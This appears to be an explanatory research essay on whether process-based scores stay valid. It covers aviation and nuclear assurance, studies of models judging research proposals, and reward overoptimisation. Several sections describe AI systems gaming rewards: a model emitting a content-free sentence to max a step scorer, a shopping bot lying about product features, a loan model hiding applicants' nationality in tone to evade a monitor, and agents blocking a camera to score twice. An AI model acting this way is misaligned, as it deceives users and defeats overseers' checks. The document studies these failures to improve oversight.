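Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public data on the defect rate that Level A achieves, on differences between the levels, or on the value of any single objective. The one comparison he cites, an analysis of aircraft code by Andy German, found no significant difference between Level A and Level B. This is weak evidence against the standard, because the two levels differ only by one objective and by how many checks require independent people. Comparing Level A with Level D would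 be much more informative.

Supporters could point to the accident record. When Rushby and Daniels wrote, more than 22,000 certified jets were flying, and investigators had not blamed software for any fatal crash in passenger service. Rushby thinks the standard probably deserves some of the credit, but so may the industry's experience, its caution, and its habit of investigating every accident. We can't tell from the record how much each contributed, because nearly every airliner has all of them. Daniels worries that companies trying to cut costs could unknowingly drop the part that matters.

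The record worsened in 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous. Daniels had already noted that most software-related incidents happened this way. Even a standard that works perfectly at checking code against requirements may not prevent such incidents.

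Daniels proposed taking an existing open-source program, having teams verify it to each level in turn, and counting the defects they found. This would show how many more defects the extra effort finds, but not how many accidents it prevents. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured in at least some useful cases, and that developers who only follow a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

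### From near misses to an accident rate

Nuclear engineers get more information out of a short accident record by studying precursors, events that could have led to an accident if more had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme of this kind since 1979. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. Analysts treat those failures as given and ask what else stood between the plant and a damaged reactor core. If the other generator fails one time in 20, a backup cooling pump one time in 20, and the crew's attempt to restore power in time one time in 5, then

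P(core damage | this event) = 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/2,000

Adding these probabilities over all precursors and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated accident rate. Five such events in 1,000 reactor-years would give 5 × (1/2,000) / 1,000, or one accident in 400,000 reactor-years. Showing that rate directly would take 1.2 million reactor-years without an accident. The estimate needs far fewer reactor-years because engineers can test the generators and pumps often enough to know how frequently they fail.

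The multiplication is valid only if the analysts have allowed for shared causes. If the storm also floods the second generator, the chance of core damage is 1 in 100, twenty times the estimate. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami that followed the earthquake flooded backup generators and electrical equipment together.

An accident whose causes produce no near misses is worse, because it adds nothing to the sum. An AI agent that attempts something harmful only when it expects to succeed unnoticed would leave no blocked attempts to count. A fall in ordinary mistakes would then lower the estimated risk without changing the actual risk.

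Waymo's record shows both the value of near misses and the danger of extrapolating from them. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane just past an entrance ramp in October 2025. Four vehicles got around it safely, but the next one hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The four safe passes were a warning that a count of crashes would have missed. But the dangerous behaviour was excessive caution, which somebody looking for the usual human faults, such as speeding or drinking, might not have recorded. Serious crashes also fell by a different proportion than milder ones. If they had fallen only as much as airbag crashes did, Waymo would have had about ten of them, not three. Estimating serious crashes from milder ones would therefore have made the cars look less safe than they were, but in another system it could make them look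 safer.

### How evidence about the process reduces testing

A careful development process should give some confidence in software before testing starts. Rushby describes how to express this confidence as the probability that the software is perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Stricter checks could raise this probability even if nobody can translate them into a failure rate.

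Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers developed in later work, combines such a belief with test results while assuming as little else as possible. Suppose an assessor gives a probability θ that the software is perfect. If it isn't, the method assumes the least favourable case, a failure rate just above the limit p that the assessor wants to rule out. Higher rates would show up sooner in testing. After n clean trials,

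P(failure rate ≤ p) ≥ θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

The table shows how many clean trials it takes to be 95% sure that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 10,000.

| Prior probability of perfection (θ) | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,000 |
| 50% | 29,000 |
| 80% | 16,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the failure rate is below the target needs a quarter of the trials that the rule of three requires for 95% confidence. One who starts out 95% confident needs none. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how the assessor arrived at that starting confidence, θ.

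Evidence that a process works can come from the record of its earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded on all n past projects, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore give 90%. But no amount of testing can show that a past product was perfect. A more realistic claim is that it fails less than once in 100,000 trials, and an assessor who is 90% sure of that for the new product needs about 8,300 clean trials. Establishing that failure rate for each of the eight earlier products takes 300,000 clean trials, or 2.4 million in all. An industry with a large fleet in service may get those trials from normal operation, but the developer of a new kind of system has no such fleet.

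The earlier products must also resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. They ask how much, if at all, experience with automatic landing systems should count as evidence about a system that controls the whole flight.

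## Do judgements of research proposals hold up once the research is done?

Funders have to judge a research plan before anyone knows whether it will work. In AI safety, some researchers hope to hand much of the field's work to AI systems, which could soon write thousands of proposals. A person or another model would have to decide which ones get staff and computing time, and it might take years to find out that a choice was poor.

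Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, treats this as a possible barrier to automating safety research at all. If people can tell good safety research from bad, they can train a system on that judgement, or at least notice when its work is poor. If they can't, the system may learn to cheat the evaluation, or its overseers may not know how to judge its output. He is fairly optimistic about research that experiments or formal proofs can check, but expects more trouble with conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking hard about it.

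### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A team at Stanford had earlier found that experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but nobody had yet tried the ideas out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written 19. All 43 ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, mathematics and safety.

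Participants chose their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning its source. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers on nearly the same scales that other reviewers had used for the ideas alone.

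| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The effectiveness score was a forecast before the research was done and an assessment of the results afterwards. On the later form, 6 means a noticeable improvement over existing methods in some tests, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means mostly no improvement. So reviewers expected the AI ideas to work fairly well, but the ideas mostly didn't improve on existing methods.

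The AI ideas dropped significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. They started ahead and finished behind on every score, but only the early lead is statistically clear. With 43 ideas, the final differences could be due to chance. (Most of them become significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent.) The study therefore shows that the early scores overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that human ideas are better. Random reviewer errors are unlikely to explain the overrating, since they would largely average out over two dozen ideas. If we treat the model and the human experts as two systems, the across-systems claim failed.

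Si and colleagues first checked whether the participants had spoiled the AI ideas while carrying them out. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups, nearly all to experimental details. Six AI proposals had called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to rate a model's outputs, and participants used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. One early reviewer had thought the use of native speakers could be a major contribution of the work. But even without those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

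Si and colleagues favour the explanation that later reviewers had much more to judge. Early reviewers often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One called an idea "pretty hard to predict" and then described the solid paper it would make if everything worked. Later reviewers could see whether the experiments had succeeded, and they also noticed missing comparisons, badly chosen metrics and heavy computing requirements, which early reviews rarely mentioned.

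This explains why scores would fall, but it doesn't explain as well why the AI ideas fell further, since reviewers of the human ideas gained the same information. Perhaps the human experts had already dropped ideas they expected, from experience, to fail, while the model could describe an untested method as confidently as a good one.

There was also little sign that the early scores picked out the better ideas within each group. For AI ideas, the correlation between early and late scores ranged from −0.32 for excitement to 0.17 for effectiveness. For human ideas, it ranged from −0.08 for novelty to 0.21 for excitement. None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, but the groups were so small that the true correlation for the effectiveness of AI ideas could be as high as about 0.5. Each score was also an average of ratings from a few reviewers who often disagreed, which makes any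 real correlation look weaker. These results therefore don't support the within-system claim, but they don't refute it either.

The late scores are still reviewers' opinions, though of real results, and a hundred hours of work may not reveal what an idea is worth in the long run. Of the 66 people who started, 23 dropped out, but only one did so because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out. Ideas about prompting also take unusually few resources to test, and current models may well write better ones than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But human experts made the early mistakes, and better models won't necessarily correct those.

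Models make similar mistakes when they review proposals. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each proposal was sound. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals that the conference's reviewers had rated unsound. Those reviewers had seen the results, so they may have noticed flaws that weren't visible in the proposals. But when other experts judged 327 of the proposals without the results, the models still approved 65% of those the experts rejected.

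Telling the models to be strict cut their approval rate for unsound plans from 74% to 20%, but it also cut the rate for sound plans from 92% to 36%. The gap between the two rates went from 18 points to 16, so the models had become harsher without getting better at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

### Comparing ideas with the papers that followed

At a hundred hours per idea, few people can afford to repeat the Stanford study. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, replays the past instead. A language model proposes research ideas using papers published before June 2023. A program then looks for similar work among 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months, and gives each idea the score of the best paper it closely resembles:

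score = 0.6 × citations (rescaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if a top conference published the paper

An idea that resembles none of the papers scores zero.

Jiang compared 100 ideas from a system that looked up earlier papers with 100 from the same model given only the name of a topic. Of the ideas based on earlier papers, 81% matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the others, and their average score was 2.5 times as high. A second model, acting as judge, rated the two sets almost equally overall (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10), but scored the ideas written without the literature higher for novelty and likely impact.

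Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.29), and those it rated more feasible tended to have higher ones (0.25). In the other set, the correlation with novelty was −0.14, which could be due to chance. Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

The scoring method would produce some of this pattern even if the judge were right. An original idea is unlike most published work, so it is more likely to match nothing and score zero. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and accepts it in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real trends. But a funder would probably prefer a good idea that nobody else is about to try. An idea that resembles a famous paper from the following year may have added nothing, because somebody was already working on it.

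Citations are also a proxy, because they measure attention, which depends on fashion and the authors' reputations as well as the quality of the work. They also seem to contribute little to this score. The median for the ideas based on earlier papers was 0.403, which looks like 0.4 for the conference and almost nothing for citations, probably because a few very highly cited papers push the rest towards zero on the rescaled measure. For a typical idea, then, "impact" mostly means that conference reviewers accepted a similar paper, which is another expert judgement.

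The model may also have seen some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, because its training data ran until December 2023, six months past the replay's cutoff. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin, but they would be one only if the training data had ended before the cutoff. Jiang also chose topics that went on to produce at least 100 papers each. These problems affect both sets of ideas, so they don't explain the difference between them, but they make it hard to say how much foresight either set showed.

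### How far safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety proposals, using experts' preferences as the reference standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments, modelled on real ones from a fellowship programme. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores.

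The main check measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. They would match by chance 50% of the time.

| Preferences between proposals that answer the same question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
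| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement, but it seems to have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence. When Baig and colleagues analysed the conversations, they attributed 17% of the disagreements to somebody misreading the proposal and 9% to somebody not knowing about earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. Experiments could settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, but not the 21% that came from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

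The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, including pairs that answer different questions. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart, which is a sensible way to build a test with clear answers. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary proposals, on which experts agreed 53% of the time, close to chance. Since two people who prefer different proposals can't both be right, the experts' average accuracy on ordinary proposals can't exceed 76.5%.

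The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and most models were near 50%. Even the 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about five points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%. Fable 5 may have done better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, with a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time. But both tests used the same few proposals.

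Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place both at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. So doing well on other tasks doesn't seem to guarantee agreement with these researchers. However, there are so few pairs that each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question improved their results on the same-question pairs by 17 points. A model that scores well below chance may therefore be telling proposals apart by a consistent standard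 that the researchers reject.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could talk to each other. One author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which fits the schedule in the paper but is very little time to judge a plan that could take somebody months to carry out.

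### When results come back within hours

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) judged models by the results of the experiments they proposed, and reached a much more favourable verdict. Each of the eight tasks has a measurable goal, such as training the best language model from specified data. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding model runs it, and the first model reads the results and decides what to try next. It can use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours. The coding model is always the same, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

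At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

to reach the same score. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. On average it needed about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the expert got in 40. Its runs cost $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

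The experts were still better at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested foresight on its own, which is closer to what an overseer does when approving a step. They showed models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the scores of earlier experiments from the same attempt, and asked what score each would get. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs made an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. The models' average error was about halfway between the two. So in this setting, the models could make useful predictions when given recent results from the same problem.

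### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE, but on four TasteVal tasks its compute multiplier was 1.12, about the same as the best expert's. Newer models are therefore not the main reason the two results differ.

Feedback probably matters more. A model that picks a poor first experiment on TasteVal finds out within hours and can try something else. On TASTE, it has to choose between two plans after only reading them. Someone who learns quickly from results may be no better than others at choosing between plans without results, as process-based oversight of slow research requires.

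TasteVal also fixes the goal in advance, so nobody has to judge whether the problem is important, a question that caused about a fifth of the disagreements between researchers on TASTE. Jaffe and Sherburn tried four tasks without telling the models how the final score would be calculated or giving them any scores along the way. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts could see the scoring while they worked, so the lower figures also understate how the models would compare with people who couldn't.

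Models may also score low on TASTE partly because it counts every disagreement with the researchers' preferences as an error. Such preferences can be wrong: the expert reviewers in Si and colleagues' study preferred ideas that turned out no better than the others. A model that agrees with the researchers half the time could therefore be choosing better or worse proposals than they do.

Testing whether the judgements hold up would require carrying out the proposals. The human-written proposals used as examples each allowed for four months, one or two researchers, and up to $15,000 a month of computing. At that rate, the 50 proposals in TASTE would take 200 to 400 researcher-months and up to $3 million of computing. They would yield 25 separate pairs, just enough to reliably distinguish a judge who is right 77% of the time from one who guesses at random. That is expensive for one benchmark,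 but relying on unchecked judgements to direct years of automated research could cost far more.

Even that experiment would cover only research that produces results within months. TasteVal's tasks are quicker still, usually taking less than ten minutes to score, and they don't include choosing the problem. Successful attempts also needed little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. The author who replied to readers of *TASTE* was unsure how well good judgement in research with clear measurements would carry over to research without them.

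Carlsmith hopes that automated experimental research can help with conceptual work indirectly, by testing the methods people use to evaluate AI output. Researchers could test those methods on questions whose answers can be checked, but someone would still have to show that the methods transfer to conceptual work. Carrying out a conceptual proposal, such as one to work out what it would mean for an AI system to be honest, mostly produces an argument, which experts also have to judge.

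## Does a process score stay valid once people or models are rewarded for it?

The model that wrote the proposals for *TASTE* had not trained on the researchers' preferences. If developers rewarded it for proposals that these researchers like, it would soon write different ones, and the researchers' record on the old proposals might not apply to the new ones. Any process score has this problem, because validation before training covers only the work that the system produces at that point. Training then shifts the work towards whatever scores highest, including anything that fools the scorer.

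Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the top score of 1.0 although the answer is worthless, and all other answers score about 0.6. A validation set of 500 random answers has a 61% chance of containing no trick at all. Developers then train the system to raise its score, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, the best result of such training is

new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^(score / β)

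where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. With β = 0.1, the trick spreads from 0.1% of answers to 5%. With β = 0.05 it reaches 75%, and with β = 0.04 it reaches 96%. The validation was accurate about the old answers, but by then the system hardly writes any of those.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so hard that its score keeps rising while the outcome stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models to score well on a proxy, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

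The simplest way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. In that case, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones (it is the square root of the KL divergence), and a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best policy is to choose among about 150 answers. Choosing among 22,000 loses a quarter of the gain.

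Developers often penalise distance from the original model as a safeguard, but in these experiments the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance. The location of the peak is also hard to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data behind the proxy but did not identify a law for its effect. A developer who tracks only the proxy score sees it rise steadily both before and after the peak.

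### How models game step scorers

The clearest evidence on process reward models comes from Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues' *Reward Under Attack* (2026). They trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with step scores as the only reward. Under a scorer from the Skywork family, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. Under Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This scorer checks for the first wrong step, so it finds no error in an answer that makes no mathematical claims.

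Testing the scorers before training could have falsely reassured a developer. When the researchers reworded solutions without changing the mathematics, scores from the Qwen scorer and a larger Skywork one barely changed, which suggests that neither was judging style. But after a model was trained against the smaller Skywork scorer, the same kind of rewording cut its average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained model had scored 0.25, so Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

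The Qwen scorer had also resisted a direct attack, in which an optimiser searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The optimiser could only add text to solutions, so it could not find that leaving the solution out would work better.

The model was probably too weak for AIME and had very few correct solutions to learn from, so gaming the score may have been the only easy way to raise it. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, give a fairer comparison. They built two step scorers from the same language model and the same set of solutions. One learned from labels that marked the first wrong step, while the other used a language model's own probabilities about where the error was instead of labels.

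When each scorer picked the best of eight answers on three mathematics tests, the chosen answers were right 60.0% of the time with the labelled scorer and 60.1% with the unlabelled one. They behaved very differently as rewards. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that trained on the labelled scorer collapsed within 50 iterations, but the same model completed its training on the unlabelled scorer with no sign of gaming. A general model of the same size eventually gamed both. So whether a reward held up depended on the model in training as well as on the scorer, and the earlier test predicted neither. (Eight other scorers got between 60.0% and 60.8% on that test, so picking among eight answers may simply be too gentle to tell scorers apart.)

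Even the fragile labelled scorer helped for a while. Gadetsky and colleagues tested a smaller model just before it began to game the scorer, and it averaged about 46% on the three tests, compared with 43% for a model trained on checked answers.

### Rubrics and stronger judges

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers have a model check each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such checks to train a model on medical and scientific questions. The judge that supplied the reward was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models rechecked the answers but played no part in the training.

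Before training, the weaker judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. At each check during training, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous check and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

A stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. When the model had trained with the stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges that rated overall quality without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger split in clinical consultations, where training raised coverage of the rubric's items by five points but lowered the appropriateness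 of the answers by 28 points, to less than half the untrained model's score. Both studies used other models' judgement as the reference standard, so neither measured what would have happened to patients.

Developers can watch for this while training runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades the model's answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family and tracks the gap between the two scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge, which is how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble the ones it writes with the rubric in view. In every run, this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it. Repeated audits against real outcomes would be more convincing, but an outcome that takes three years to arrive is too late to help developers decide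 when to stop a training run that lasts a few days.

### Letting checked answers overrule the step scores

*VeriGate*, from May 2026, limits the damage in mathematics by using step scores only where checked answers have nothing to teach. In the standard method, a model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the rewards. For one small model, this happened on 46% of the problems in its training set. The method changes what happens on those problems:

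1. The model writes several solutions, and a program checks the final answers.
2. If some answers are right and some are wrong, only the answers count.
3. If all of them are wrong, the step scores take over. Each step gets credit for its own score and for the scores of all later steps, and training favours steps whose total is above the average for that problem.

The comparison with the average blocks one kind of gaming. A stock phrase that raises every total on a problem by the same amount gives no step an advantage, but a phrase that raises some totals more than others would still favor some steps.

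When the researchers rewarded each solution with the product of its step scores and ignored the answers, the small model solved 31% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71% after training on answers alone and 72% with the gate. Across six tests, average accuracy rose from 24.8% with answers alone to 27.8% with the gate for the small model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a larger one. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% average the relative improvements on each test, so the larger model solving three AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50% gain. The gate therefore mainly prevented the harm that step scores do on their own. On a set of especially hard problems, the share of correct answers stayed close to zero with or without the method.

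The gate also needs an answer check on every problem. Without outcomes, the checker can never find a difference between attempts, so the step scores would decide every case. When the researchers tested that arrangement by removing the gate, the small model averaged 21.7% across the six tests, compared with 24.8% after training on answers alone.

### Training on simulated hindsight

Developers could simulate the missing outcomes, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. The bot is given a table of three products, each with a price and eight features, some unspecified. The shopper can't see the features and has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. After talking to the bot, the shopper buys one product or none.

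The true utility is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable one gives a utility of 1. A larger language model played the shoppers and rated the conversations by comparing them in pairs, so no people took part in the training.

In the usual version, the simulated shopper rated the service right after the conversation. As training went on, ratings rose and true utility fell. One bot ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71, so at least 71% of its shoppers bought something unsuitable. It had learned to make false promises. In one conversation, it assured a shopper that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did.

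In the other version, the shopper chose a product, a model simulated what the shopper would later discover about it, and the shopper then gave a rating. This reversed the trend in utility. The same kind of bot reached an average utility of +0.18, with a lower rating of 0.41. It also learned to say when no product met the requirement. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

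Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of bot on 200 people.

| | Bot trained on immediate ratings | Bot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the purchase fitted | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish between the two bots. They correlated with true utility for the bot trained on hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other. A developer who had validated the ratings on the more honest bot would have been wrong to trust them for the less honest bot. The participants chose among fixed questions, read prepared replies and made imaginary purchases, so real shoppers might have been harder to mislead.

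### Why a wrong simulator might be good enough

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate for the method to help. A shopper who rates the bot immediately is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the bot can raise the rating by making that prediction too optimistic. The bot's claims cannot mislead a simulator that never sees the conversation. If the simulator wrongly lists a certain television as having 8K resolution, that error stays the same whatever the bot says, so the bot gains nothing by lying to it. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the bot's own, less accurate model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

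This argument removes the bot's incentive to distort the simulator's assumptions, but the bot can still gain by exploiting assumptions that are already wrong. Suppose the simulator assumes that extended warranties always pay out. The bot can't make that error worse, but it can sell more warranties, and the simulated buyers will be satisfied with them. The experiments had little chance of revealing this problem, because whether a television meets a stated requirement is a simple question of fact, while a simulator for a thirty-year policy would have to get far more right.

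The paper's theorem does not cover errors in the simulator either. It concerns raters who see only the first N steps of what follows. Leaving out the later steps changes the comparison between two courses of action by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. A longer simulation makes this error as small as anyone likes, but only if what it shows is true.

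A smaller gap is that the rater still knows what the bot said and may be swayed by its tone. Another is that, in the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a bot that talked them out of a good purchase would have kept its rating.

### MONA with ideal and learned approval

MONA takes the opposite approach and keeps outcomes out of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in Camera Dropbox, a toy environment where an agent pushes boxes around a small grid. The designers want the agent to push one box into a hole. The round ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns a point, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice.

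Heath repackaged the published code and data and added approvals that a model had to learn. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these results:

| | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ideal approvals came from calculating exactly how useful each move is to an agent that does the task properly. No real overseer could do this calculation. For the learned approvals, Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward.

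The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because the agent mostly failed to do anything useful. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, the agent might learn the task, the hack, or neither. The classifiers also needed examples of the hack to learn from, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't recognise.

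### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer whose approvals are poor would want to improve them by looking at results. Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of doing this, using simulated loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

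Ordinary training taught the model to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary without the monitor detecting it. The model described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but presented identical finances as a concern when the applicant was English. Training with MONA, where approval depended only on how the summary looked, did not produce this behaviour.

The researchers then changed how they set the approval for each summary. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. Training still passed no credit back from later steps, but the hack returned. The model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen copy detected it. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback. They argue that for future superhuman systems it will be safer to rely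 on foresight and use other methods against misleading single steps.

Hindsight helped the shoppers but did harm in the loan test because the two outcomes measured different things. Whether a television has 8K resolution is close to what the shopper cares about, so a bot that improves this outcome is doing its job. The loan outcome rewarded discrimination, so taking it into account gave the model a reason to discriminate. An overseer who considers outcomes gives better-grounded approvals, but the system again has a reason to exploit whatever the outcome measure leaves out.

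Overseers can partly avoid this problem by learning from outcomes that the system in training could not have affected, such as the results of finished projects by other people or older systems. The system could not then tamper with the evidence behind its approvals. But the approvals are reliable only as far as the old projects resemble the new ones, and the system can still exploit anything the overseers learned wrongly, as the shopping bot could with warranties.

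### Holding people to process or to outcomes

Psychologists have run similar experiments on people. Under process accountability, people expect to justify how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they answer for how it turned out. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also have a legitimate reason to ask, and should care about accuracy and about how people reason more than about a particular result. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to drift towards its views.

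That last condition is a problem for AI training because a system that receives thousands of approvals learns in detail what its overseer likes, whereas a person who faces a review panel once may have to guess.

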